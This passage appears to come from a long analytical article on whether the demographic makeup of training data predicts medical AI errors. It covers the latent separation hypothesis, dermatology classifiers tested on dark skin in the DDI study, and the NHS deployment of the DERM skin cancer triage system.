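The same trait can matter in one task and not in another. A patient's sex made almost no difference for chest X-rays but a difference of nearly six points for skin lesions, well beyond the one-point change from a random split. The effects also depended on how much of the model the researchers retrained. When they retrained only the last layer, the largest slope was 2.0 points. The first examples from a group tended to count for more, as the scaling law would suggest. When a group's share was below 10% or above 90%, error changed about twice as steeply as it did overall.

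Alloula and colleagues tested whether three common explanations account for which groups are sensitive. Readers of coverage statements rely on one of these, a small share of the pre-training data, but its correlation with sensitivity was not statistically significant in any of the three real-world datasets. For example, patients with tubes or other support devices appear in only about 23% of the chest X-rays, but accuracy on them did not change with their share when the researchers retrained the last layer.

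Poor starting performance was a better guide, but still an unreliable one. In the comments (a correlation of 0.93) and the chest X-rays (0.52), groups on which the model began badly gained more from extra data, but the skin lesions showed no such pattern (0.06). An uneven mix of positive and negative cases was strongly related to sensitivity in the comments but unrelated to it in the other two datasets.

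### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which the last layer uses to produce an answer. If each list is treated as a point, inputs with similar representations lie close together. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data affects how well the model serves it when the group's points lie apart from everyone else's. They call this the latent separation hypothesis.

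Suppose a network represents fluid around the lungs in much the same way for women as for men. A last layer that has learned to recognise the condition in men will then recognise it in women too, and more images of women will add little. But fluid looks different in a side-view X-ray than in a frontal one. If the network also represents the two views differently, the last layer needs side-view examples to learn to separate sick from healthy patients in those images. A test of whether the network represents two groups differently has to compare sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy. Otherwise, the groups could look different only because one has a larger share of sick patients.

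The coloured digits test the hypothesis on a task where the relevant features are known. To tell odd digits from even ones, a network has to recognise something about their shape, and colour is irrelevant. The measured separation between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the separation between red and green digits, which was close to that of a random split. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the share of low and high digits will matter and the share of each colour won't. Accuracy on low digits fell sharply as their share of the fine-tuning set dropped, while accuracy on red digits hardly depended on whether the set contained any. Both pairs of groups had equal shares in pre-training, equal starting accuracy and an equal mix of odd and even digits, so none of the common explanations could have predicted the difference.

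### What the theorem guarantees

Alloula and colleagues measure separation as total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' points fall in any given region, and it runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups with no overlap. Suppose the distance is at most ε within each correct answer. Now take two versions of the last layer, trained on sets that differ only in the groups' shares. The theorem states that, for either group,

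difference in accuracy on the group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

For example, if ε is 0.02 and the two versions differ by half a point overall, their accuracy on the group can differ by at most 4.5 points.

The points for everyone are a mixture of the two groups' points, so each group's points lie within ε of the mixture. A version's accuracy on the sick is the probability that a sick person's point falls in the region it labels "sick", and likewise for the healthy. Its accuracy on a group therefore differs from its overall accuracy by at most ε. The two versions' accuracies on one group then differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies.

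The theorem assumes a yes-or-no task, a fixed test population and a network whose representations stay the same while the last layer changes. It guarantees that a group's share has little effect when the separation is small, but it does not show that the effect is large when the separation is large. Once ε reaches 0.5, the theorem sets no limit on the effect. For the skin lesions, even a random split had a measured separation above 0.25, so the theorem allowed accuracy on any of the groups to differ by more than 50 points.

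The theorem uses the distance between groups across all the numbers in a representation jointly, but Alloula and colleagues measured the distance for one number at a time and took the average. Two groups can look alike on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine, so a low measured distance doesn't establish the theorem's guarantee. Experiments are needed to show whether the measured distance is a good predictor.

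### How well separation predicts sensitivity

In all three real-world datasets, groups with greater separation were more sensitive to their share of the data. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole model or trained one from scratch. Separation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in sensitivity at the low end of that range and most of it at the high end. Each correlation is based on a handful of traits.

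One result does not fit the hypothesis well. The separation between images of skin lesions on the trunk and those on the arms or legs was about the same as between two randomly chosen groups, yet when the researchers retrained the whole model, accuracy on a group rose by 8.2 points as its share of the training data increased. The measurements for this dataset may be unreliable, because its smallest group contained only 60 images and small samples tend to exaggerate separation.

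A correlation between separation and sensitivity could arise because some other property causes both. To test for a causal link, Alloula and colleagues pre-trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty that pushed the groups' representations closer together. Separation fell by 13%, and the average slope fell from one point to zero. But the slope was already small, and overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

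A more practical test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two radiology models that other developers had pre-trained on more than a million images each. Separation was greatest for groups based on the type of image, followed by age, ethnicity and gender, so the hypothesis predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by image type would matter most. Balancing by X-ray view or scanner type did raise average accuracy on the groups by about 3 points, while balancing by race or gender had little effect. A coverage statement that lists patients by race and gender but leaves out the scanners would therefore omit the shares that mattered most here.

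Alloula and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the null results. They compared white patients with all others, and a model's performance may not depend on that split but still depend on the share of a smaller ethnic group within it. Every task had two possible answers, and every trait divided people into two groups. They kept the size of the training set fixed, so they did not test what happens when developers add data for one group without removing any for another. The method also does not identify the best mix of groups. They did not test skin tone or accent.

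### Why studies of balancing disagree

Alloula and colleagues found almost no effect from balancing men and women in chest X-ray data, but many researchers have reported that balancing groups helps. In one of the best-known studies, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases from chest X-rays, keeping the number of sick patients equal between the sexes. When one sex supplied only 25% of the images, average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal split. A balanced set served each sex about as well as a set of only that sex.

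Differences in pre-training may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Larrazabal and colleagues used networks pre-trained only on everyday photographs, so a training set without women left them with no X-rays of women. Alloula and colleagues pre-trained their model on 33,237 chest X-rays of both sexes and removed women only from the fine-tuning data. A reader who finds a group missing from a fine-tuning set should therefore check whether the model's earlier training data included it.

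The effect of a group's share also depends on the disease. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on the same two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. They used one image per patient, because some patients had contributed more than a hundred. The share of women in training strongly affected the results for some diseases, but for others, models did better on one sex whatever the mix. In the NIH data, models detected a collapsed lung better in men even after training only on women, while in CheXpert they detected it better in women.

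That reversal is evidence against a biological explanation. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can obscure parts of the lungs even for human radiologists, which would raise the minimum error rate for women. But the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped the breasts out of the images. They also tested models trained on each dataset against the other, and found large gaps only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The gap came from something about those images or their labels, and changing the mix of men and women in the training data would not have removed it.

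Besides a group's share of the training data, a model's accuracy may depend on whether patients have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients without a drain, whatever their sex. Such a model has partly learned to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Training on equal numbers of men and women would not by itself correct this.

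In other studies, balancing works because it removes a misleading clue. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) defined groups by combining a trait with the correct answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women have blond hair but only 2% of the men, so a model can use a male face as evidence against blond hair. Discarding images until all the combinations were equally common removed that clue. Across four datasets, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 73.5% to 78.8% on average. A coverage statement for CelebA could report that 42% of the images show men, which looks adequate, without revealing that blond men make up less than 1%.

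Idrissi and colleagues balanced toxic and harmless online comments within each group, and accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 61.3% to 71.8%. Alloula and colleagues later studied the same comments, but the two findings are compatible because the later study changed only how many comments came from each group.

Balancing can also have a large effect when a group has very few examples. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, fine-tuned an image model on 128 photographs to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. When 10% of the photographs came from Dollar Street, the model's top five guesses included the right object 8.4% of the time. With a 20% share, or about 13 more Dollar Street photographs, this rose to 21.7%. That was still poor, but better than the 13.1% reached by a model pre-trained on more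 diverse images and fine-tuned on the original mix. Anyone choosing between these two models from documentation of the pre-training data alone would have picked the less accurate one.

Some studies that support balancing training data don't measure accuracy for each group. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models that match images to text, and found that balancing the data weakened the models' associations between gender and occupation. This supports balancing data, but it doesn't show that a model recognises objects or diseases better for a group with a larger share of the data.

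Developers who want more examples from a group often have to get them from a new source, whose data differs in other ways too. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and compared the change in each ethnic group's share with the change in accuracy for that group. They found no statistically significant relationship for any group. The choice of hospital mattered more. On average, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

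Some of the groups were small enough for chance to hide a real effect. At one hospital, patients recorded as "Other" would make up only about 20 of the 400 in a test set. Still, the result challenges the scaling law's assumption that one example from a group is as good as another. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was more closely linked to the difference between the share of a group's patients a model flags and the share who have the outcome. When adding a hospital reduced that difference, accuracy tended to rise. Part of this link is arithmetic, since a model that flags 30% of a group in which 10% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. To calculate the difference, a hospital needs its own patients' outcomes, which no description of the training data can supply.

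## Did mostly pale-skinned training sets foretell errors on dark skin?

Most public skin cancer datasets come from places where most patients have pale skin, so we would expect classifiers trained on them to miss more cancers on dark skin. For years nobody could check this properly, because no public test set contained biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built such a test set and ran three classifiers on it.

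Their dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), contains 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Staff took most of the pictures with a smartphone from about six inches away. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type from the photographs and notes from an in-person visit, which makes these labels more trustworthy than most. The set includes 207 photographs of dark skin (types V and VI). For each of these lesions, the researchers looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, from the same three-year period, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, which gave them 208 more photographs. The dark-skinned group had 48 cancers and the light-skinned group had 49.

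ModelDerm, the first classifier, is an online service whose developers trained it on white and Asian patients. Daneshjou and colleagues trained the second, DeepDerm, on images from five sources, following the method of a well-known 2017 classifier. They trained the third, the HAM10000 model, with the same design but only on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that doctors hold against the skin. The patients in both of their training sets were mostly white. These general descriptions don't include counts by skin type, so they support a prediction that the classifiers would do worse on dark skin, but not a prediction of how much worse.

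| AUROC | Own test set | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Share of the fall already present on light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 76% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 71% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 57% |

All three classifiers performed worse on dark skin, as predicted. They were all tested on the same photographs, so this is weaker support than three independent results would be. The estimates are also imprecise because each group included so few cancers. For the HAM10000 model, the 95% confidence interval is 0.63 to 0.79 on light skin and 0.48 to 0.67 on dark skin.

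These figures come from the preprint. The article appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2022, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) quotes the same six AUROCs for light and dark skin from that published version.

### Missed cancers

Daneshjou and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity using the cut-off that suited each classifier's original test data, as a commercial developer might. They also asked three dermatologists to judge the same photographs and took the majority vote.

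| | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin | Specificity, light skin | Specificity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 75% | 89% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 38% | 68% |
| HAM10000 model | 2% | 6% | 99% | 99% |
| Dermatologists | 84% | 40% | 60% | 79% |

(For the dermatologists, the preprint's text gives sensitivities of 72% and 59%, but only the figures in its results table, used here, fit the p-value it reports.)

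DeepDerm caught 34 of 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of 48 on dark skin, a difference that chance would almost never produce. ModelDerm's gap was also statistically significant. On dark skin, DeepDerm flagged 23% of the cancers and 32% of the harmless lesions, so its flags were not evidence of cancer.

ModelDerm and DeepDerm raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. They tended to give lower scores to dark-skinned patients' lesions, cancerous or not, so part of the gap in sensitivity comes from using one cut-off for all skin tones. A lower cut-off for dark skin would have caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. That would not have fixed DeepDerm, whose AUROC on dark skin was no better than chance.

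The HAM10000 model's performance complicates choosing between products by their coverage of skin tones. Although its training patients were mostly white, it had the highest AUROC on DDI as a whole, at 0.67, compared with 0.65 for ModelDerm and 0.56 for DeepDerm. Its lead over ModelDerm is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that ModelDerm's more varied patients made it the better classifier on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that cleaner labels may have helped the HAM10000 model, since every cancer in its training set had been confirmed by biopsy. ModelDerm did have the smallest performance gap between light and dark skin, as one would expect from its coverage.

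A buyer who chose by AUROC would have done no better. At its original cut-off, the HAM10000 model detected 68% of cancers in its own test set and 6% in DDI.

### Most of the fall came before dark skin

All three classifiers lost more AUROC between their own test sets and DDI's light-skinned patients than between DDI's light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. A reader who knew only the exact mix of skin types in the training data would have correctly predicted worse performance on dark skin, but would have expected little or no drop on light skin and so badly overestimated how well the classifiers would do.

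The figures show where ModelDerm's scores dropped but don't isolate a cause for either drop, so they don't establish that skin tone caused about a quarter of the fall and other things caused the rest. Much besides the hospital changed between the original test sets and DDI. The HAM10000 model had learned from dermatoscope images but was tested on phone photographs. DDI includes rare diseases that are scarce in the training data. And doctors biopsy the lesions they are unsure about, so DDI's harmless lesions look more like cancer than ordinary moles do.

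Comparing raw drops in AUROC also makes whichever change comes first look larger, because a classifier can't do much worse than 0.5. DeepDerm was already down to 0.61 on light skin, so it had only 0.11 left to lose, and it lost all of it on dark skin. If we measure performance as the distance above 0.5, the move to DDI removed 71% of DeepDerm's performance, 48% of the HAM10000 model's and 67% of ModelDerm's. The move from light to dark skin then removed 100%, 68% and 64% of what was left. On that scale, dark skin mattered about as much as everything else together, or more.

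No one tested the classifiers on dark-skinned patients photographed under the original conditions, so the gap there might be larger or smaller than the one in DDI.

### Rarer cancers on dark skin

The light and dark groups were only loosely matched by diagnosis. When Daneshjou and colleagues couldn't find the same diagnosis on light skin, they accepted a similar one, to keep the proportion of cancers equal. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin were. The rest were diseases such as Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that appears in the skin and can resemble a rash.

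Daneshjou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only common diseases, both harmless and malignant.

| AUROC | All diseases, light skin | All diseases, dark skin | Common diseases, light skin | Common diseases, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

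The dermatologists' gap on the full set was about as large as the classifiers', and it disappeared for common diseases. This suggests that the cancers on dark skin were harder for both dermatologists and classifiers to recognise in photographs. ModelDerm's gap also disappeared for common diseases, but DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model, the two classifiers trained mostly on white patients, kept most of theirs. This pattern would be expected if poor skin-tone coverage caused the errors, but it rests on 16 cancers.

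If the cancers on dark skin had included the same proportion of common types as those on light skin, and each classifier had caught common and rare cancers at the rates it actually did, DeepDerm's sensitivity on dark skin would have been about 30% instead of 23%, and ModelDerm's about 22% instead of 12%. Both are still far below their results on light skin. On this rough estimate, the excess of rare cancers accounts for about a seventh of DeepDerm's gap in sensitivity and a third of ModelDerm's. The counts are tiny (DeepDerm caught 5 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin, and ModelDerm 4), so these fractions could easily be quite different in a larger sample.

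### What happened after retraining

If a lack of suitable training data caused the gap, supplying the data should close it. Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model on 60% of the DDI photographs, used 20% to choose the best version and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results. (They had no access to ModelDerm's internals, so they couldn't retrain it.)

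The gap in AUROC between light and dark skin closed in both models. DeepDerm's AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's reached 0.74 on light skin and 0.77 on dark skin.

The study's best evidence that the training data was responsible is that the HAM10000 model gained 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light skin after training on the new photographs. These came from the same clinics and the same kinds of phone for both groups, so adapting to phone pictures can't by itself explain the difference. But the new data added both dark skin and the rare cancers concentrated among dark-skinned patients, and either could have produced the improvement. A comparison run on the light-skinned photographs alone would have helped to separate them.

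The test portions were also very small, each with about ten cancers on dark skin. The 656 photographs come from 570 patients, so a random split could put photographs of the same person in both the training and test data.

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review, cites the DDI study as showing that demographic balance alone does not resolve bias. That may well be true, but the fine-tuning experiment can't establish it, because the experiment never varied the balance of skin types alone.

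The study's labelling results give a better reason to doubt that equal numbers would be enough. Developers often have dermatologists label training images by eye. In DDI, the majority vote of the three dermatologists would have marked 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as harmless, compared with 8 of the 49 on light skin. Among common cancers, the figures would have been 6 of 16 and 3 of 42. A developer could therefore collect as many photographs of dark skin as of light skin, publish an accurate coverage statement, and still teach the classifier to miss cancer on dark skin.

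### The argument that disease mix matters more

Some researchers think the attention to skin tone is misplaced. Patients at a general practice or a clinic in a new country differ from those at a skin cancer clinic in their diseases as well as their skin tone. A classifier may fail on a dark-skinned patient with eczema only because its training set contained no eczema.

In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model that chooses among 419 skin conditions. They counted an answer as correct if the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was among the model's top three. The model was right on 82.6% of held-out cases from sources like those in its training data. On cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco, accuracy fell to 73.6% with photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% with those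 taken by patients.

Age, sex and skin type were not significantly associated with errors, but several categories of disease were. Infections, for instance, were more common in the new clinics than in the training data, while acne, eczema and psoriasis were less common. When Rikhye and colleagues picked 500 of the clinicians' cases to match the training data's mix of conditions, accuracy rose to 83.6%, eliminating the fall.

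A retraining experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding a random fifth of the new clinics' cases to the training data raised accuracy on the clinicians' photographs only from 72.6% to 74.2%. When the researchers instead chose the added cases to favour conditions that had been scarce in training, accuracy reached 83.7%. For this model, choosing cases by disease improved accuracy far more than adding local patients at random.

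The finding about skin type is much less certain. Only 63 patients were recorded as type V or VI, about 4% of those with a known type, and the type was unknown for more than 500 others. With 63 cases, an accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a ten-point gap on dark skin could easily have gone unnoticed. The model also covers every kind of skin complaint, so a good average might hide poor results on cancer.

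People often read the results of a 2019 international competition as further evidence about disease mix. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed 129 algorithms that 64 teams had trained on 25,331 images from Vienna and Barcelona. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy across diseases was 82.0% on the Vienna test images but 58.8% on the Barcelona test images, which the organisers had chosen to resemble everyday practice.

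Diseases missing from the training data explain only part of this. The median algorithm scored 0.68 on the Vienna images and 0.49 on Barcelona images of diseases it had been trained on. Including the missing diseases lowered the Barcelona score to 0.42. So about three quarters of the fall occurred on harder images of diseases that were in the training data. Nobody had labelled the patients' skin tone, so we can't tell from the competition whether it mattered more or less than disease.

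It does reveal a weakness in statements about where training images came from. Both hospitals had contributed images, so a reader who saw "Vienna and Barcelona" in the documentation and planned to use an algorithm in Barcelona would have had no reason to expect trouble.

When images were of diseases absent from the training data, the 25 best algorithms mistook 47% of them for cancer. Many of these images showed scars or inflamed skin, whose pink colour resembles basal cell carcinoma. The organisers had asked teams to flag unfamiliar diseases as unknown, but the algorithms did so for only 11% of the images, about the rate expected from guessing at random among nine categories. A general practice could have foreseen this problem from a list of the diseases in the training data, and such a list is much easier to compile than a count of skin types.

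### An attempt to compare the two directly

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both effects with the same models in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They froze four networks and trained only a simple final layer on each test collection. One had been trained on skin cancer images, including HAM10000. DermLIP and MONET had been trained on broader dermatology images and text, and DINOv3 on everyday photographs.

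For disease, Kunwor and colleagues compared balanced accuracy on familiar tumours and moles with that on SCIN, which consists mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that cancer datasets leave out. For skin tone, they used DDI and calculated the difference in performance between the best and worst of its three skin type groups.

| | Familiar diseases | SCIN | Fall | Skin-tone gap in DDI |
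|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone in all four models. Their results clearly support this only for the cancer model. For DermLIP the two effects are nearly equal, and for DINOv3 the effect of skin tone is slightly larger.

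Even for the cancer model, the comparison mixes different scales. The DDI task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5, while the disease tasks have seven or eight, so guessing scores about 0.13. If both scales are adjusted so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, the cancer model's drop on unfamiliar diseases is about 0.49 and its skin-tone gap is 0.28. The drop is still larger, but by a factor of less than two instead of three. However, the skin-tone gap is the difference between the best and worst of three groups with only 55 to 77 test images each. A difference measured this way is never negative and tends to exaggerate the true gap.

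The larger problem is that Kunwor and colleagues trained the final layer on DDI, where nearly a third of the photographs show dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues had already found that training on DDI closes the gap. Both sides of the dispute would therefore expect a small gap here, and we can't tell from it how the cancer model would perform on dark-skinned patients if a clinic used it without retraining. The direction of the gap also varied, with the cancer model doing worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

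The disease result is harder to dismiss, because the cancer model scored 0.21 on SCIN even with a final layer trained on SCIN. To find out why, Kunwor and colleagues looked at the ten images each network represented as most similar to a given image, and counted how many showed the same kind of disease. The cancer model scored 0.42 above chance on images like those it was trained on, but only 0.06 above chance on SCIN, where it barely distinguished one kind of rash from another. On SCIN, DermLIP scored 0.23 above chance, and DINOv3, which had no special training in dermatology, scored 0.16 above chance.

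Kunwor and colleagues infer that narrow training on cancer had discarded features that help tell eczema from ringworm. But the cancer model had learned from dermatoscope images, and SCIN consists of ordinary photographs, so the difference in cameras probably contributed to what they describe as an effect of disease.

### The argument that skin-tone imbalance is the main cause

By contrast, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* that skin tone bias is the main factor behind differences in performance. They trained three kinds of network on HAM10000 and estimated each patient's skin tone from the colour of the pixels around the lesion, which can be unreliable when lighting varies.

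About 80% of the images in their results by skin type were of type I, the palest, but accuracy did not simply follow a group's share of the images. The networks classified 84% to 85% of type I images correctly, compared with 88% to 95% for types II, III and IV, and 92% to 100% for the 12 images of type V. Accuracy was low only for type VI, at 25% to 50%, which means each network classified one or two of the four images correctly.

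Accuracy can be misleading here because most HAM10000 images show harmless moles, and a group with more moles is easier to classify. On the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, most of the networks did better on type I than on types II and III, but worse than on type IV. This still isn't the order we would expect from the shares.

Paxton and colleagues rely mainly on finer comparisons. They measured how far each image's skin tone was from the typical tone in the training data, grouped images by that distance, and checked whether accuracy was higher in groups with more training images. They repeated this with 11 measures of distance. For one of the three networks, the correlation between accuracy and the number of training images ranged from −0.43 to 0.95, and for the other two it was negative for about half the measures. The result therefore depends largely on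 which measure is used.

Paxton and colleagues also found that accuracy fell among the palest images as the calculated tone became more extreme. Some of these tone values are so extreme that the pixels must be bluish, which probably reflects lighting or processing more than skin. They acknowledge that the dataset's makers had adjusted the images' brightness and hue, which may have distorted the calculated tones.

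The proposed remedy, giving images of rare skin tones more weight in training, would be good evidence about the cause if it reliably helped. In one network, it weakened the link between accuracy and the number of training images for most distance measures, but the benefit was smaller or less consistent in the other two. A conventional version, which weighted images by skin type and disease, raised one network's score on type VI from one image in four to three in four, but lowered another's from two in four to one in four.

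Neither side has run the two controlled training experiments that would settle the question, one varying only the share of dark-skinned patients and the other varying only the mix of diseases. These studies also didn't measure how far apart the networks represent the same disease on light and dark skin. The latent separation hypothesis would use that distance to predict whether the share of dark-skinned patients matters. There is good evidence that missing diseases cause large failures, and reasonable but weaker evidence that missing skin tones cause some of the failures on dark skin.

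### How large is the gap elsewhere?

DDI is one dataset from one university's clinics, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined six studies and estimated an AUROC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. They report the 0.07 difference as statistically significant but give no confidence interval for it.

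The 0.07 figure agrees in direction with DDI, but it is too unreliable for a buyer to use in a forecast. Tjiu and Lu list the DDI study as having 1,850 test images and an AUROC of 0.90, but the dataset has 656 images and the three original classifiers scored between 0.56 and 0.67. Elsewhere, their review lists another of the six studies as reporting only accuracy, which would leave no AUROC to combine. Their rules also allowed them to infer skin tone from a study's location when they had nothing better. For example, they treat Taiwan as types III to IV, which spans their lighter and darker groups.

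A small test of consumer apps found no clear gap between skin tones in detecting cancer. Shah and Agarwal showed 102 DDI photographs, half of them cancers, to three skin-scanning apps and to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Together, they caught 42.7% of cancers on light skin, 55.9% on types III and IV, and 41.2% on dark skin. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 17 cancers in each group, only a very large gap would have reached significance. The apps named the exact disease correctly in 25.0% of attempts on light skin and 18.4% on dark skin, a difference in the expected direction.

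Near-equal sensitivity was no comfort to anyone using these apps. They missed more than half of all the cancers, including 62.5% of the melanomas.

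## What happened when a skin cancer system with a known coverage gap went into use?

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is a classifier that English NHS hospitals use to triage suspected skin cancer. Skin Analytics, the London company that makes it, tested it almost entirely on pale-skinned patients. If thin coverage predicts failure, we would expect DERM to miss cancers in patients with dark skin. Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, DERM has been used in hospitals since 2020, so there are records to check this prediction against.

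### How DERM fits into a cancer referral

GPs in England put more than 650,000 people with suspected skin cancer on an urgent referral pathway in 2023/24, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, estimates that only 6% of these referrals turn out to be skin cancer. Dermatologists are scarce and spend much of their time on harmless lesions.

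Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe how two hospital trusts used DERM to reduce that load. A photographer or healthcare assistant photographed the lesion using a smartphone with a dermatoscope attachment, and DERM gave it one of seven labels, ranging from melanoma to benign. The label was the most serious one whose score crossed a set threshold, even when a harmless explanation was more likely. If DERM labelled any of a patient's lesions as something other than benign, a hospital dermatologist reviewed the case. If it labelled them all benign, the patient could leave the urgent pathway after a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked the decision, which the NHS calls a second read.

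Some hospitals have since dropped the second read. A clinician in East Anglia told NICE that the trust's dermatologists stopped doing it for benign lesions in September 2024. After that, DERM could discharge a patient without a doctor looking at the pictures.

Staff send lesions on the palms, soles or nails straight to a dermatologist instead of using DERM. Thomas and colleagues note that these are the places where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Any figure for DERM's accuracy on dark skin therefore leaves out many of these patients' melanomas.

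### The gap on record

In *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023) reported a trial of DERM at four NHS trusts. They recruited 572 patients between June 2020 and February 2022. Of the 544 in the main analysis, 12 (2.2%) had Fitzpatrick types IV to VI. Five of those 12 had type V or VI, and none of the five had cancer.

DERM's sensitivity for cancer was about 95%, though the trial missed its main targets, which were to show AUROCs above 0.9 for two common skin cancers. Skin type had no significant effect on accuracy, but the trial included no cancers in skin types V and VI, so it couldn't have detected a loss of sensitivity there. Marsden and colleagues acknowledged that the results might not apply to patients with darker skin, and suggested that only monitoring after launch might reach enough of them.

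The 2.2% figure describes the patients in a test, not the training data. It was published in October 2023, about three years after hospitals began using DERM. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) now warn more directly that the company has evaluated DERM mainly on skin types I to IV and that clinicians should use it "with caution" on other types. Even that range seems broader than the trial supports, since only seven of its patients had type IV.

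### Sixteen months in two hospital trusts

Thomas and colleagues analysed 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes from University Hospitals Birmingham and West Suffolk, covering July 2021 to October 2022. Skin Analytics replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022.

| | Birmingham, version A | West Suffolk, version A | Birmingham, version B | West Suffolk, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
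| Lesions | 4,635 | 709 | 2,585 | 642 |
| Sensitivity for cancer | 96.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Specificity for benign lesions | 49.4% | 40.7% | 73.4% | 70.1% |
| Skin type not recorded | 62.7% | 0.1% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Lesions recorded as type V or VI | 28 | 2 | 60 | 4 |

Overall, DERM identified 1,117 of 1,150 cancers (97%) and cleared 3,170 of 5,436 benign lesions (58%).

Recording skin type was optional, and in Birmingham's first period staff left it blank for 62.7% of lesions. If the unrecorded lesions in each period had the same mix of skin types as the recorded ones, Birmingham's two periods together had about 80 more lesions of types V and VI than the table shows, and nobody can now tell how DERM performed on them.

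That leaves 94 lesions. One was a basal cell carcinoma, a common and usually slow-growing cancer, and DERM correctly referred it. DERM also referred two precancerous lesions. Three were atypical moles awaiting a face-to-face assessment, and the other 88 were benign. DERM cleared 39 of the 88, a specificity of 44%.

That specificity is surprisingly low, given that most of the 94 lesions went through version B. If DERM had cleared benign lesions in these patients at the average rate for their trust and period, it would have cleared about 57 of the 88. It cleared 18 fewer, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. These patients may have had different kinds of benign lesion, which could explain some of the gap, but DERM appears to have raised more false alarms on dark skin.

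The opposite happened in Diverse Dermatology Images, where two classifiers raised fewer false alarms on dark skin and missed more cancers. A false alarm from DERM sends the patient to a dermatologist, which takes time and causes worry but is much less dangerous than a missed cancer. A system that raises more alarms may also miss fewer cancers, but the hospitals had only one cancer with which to check this.

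### One cancer out of one

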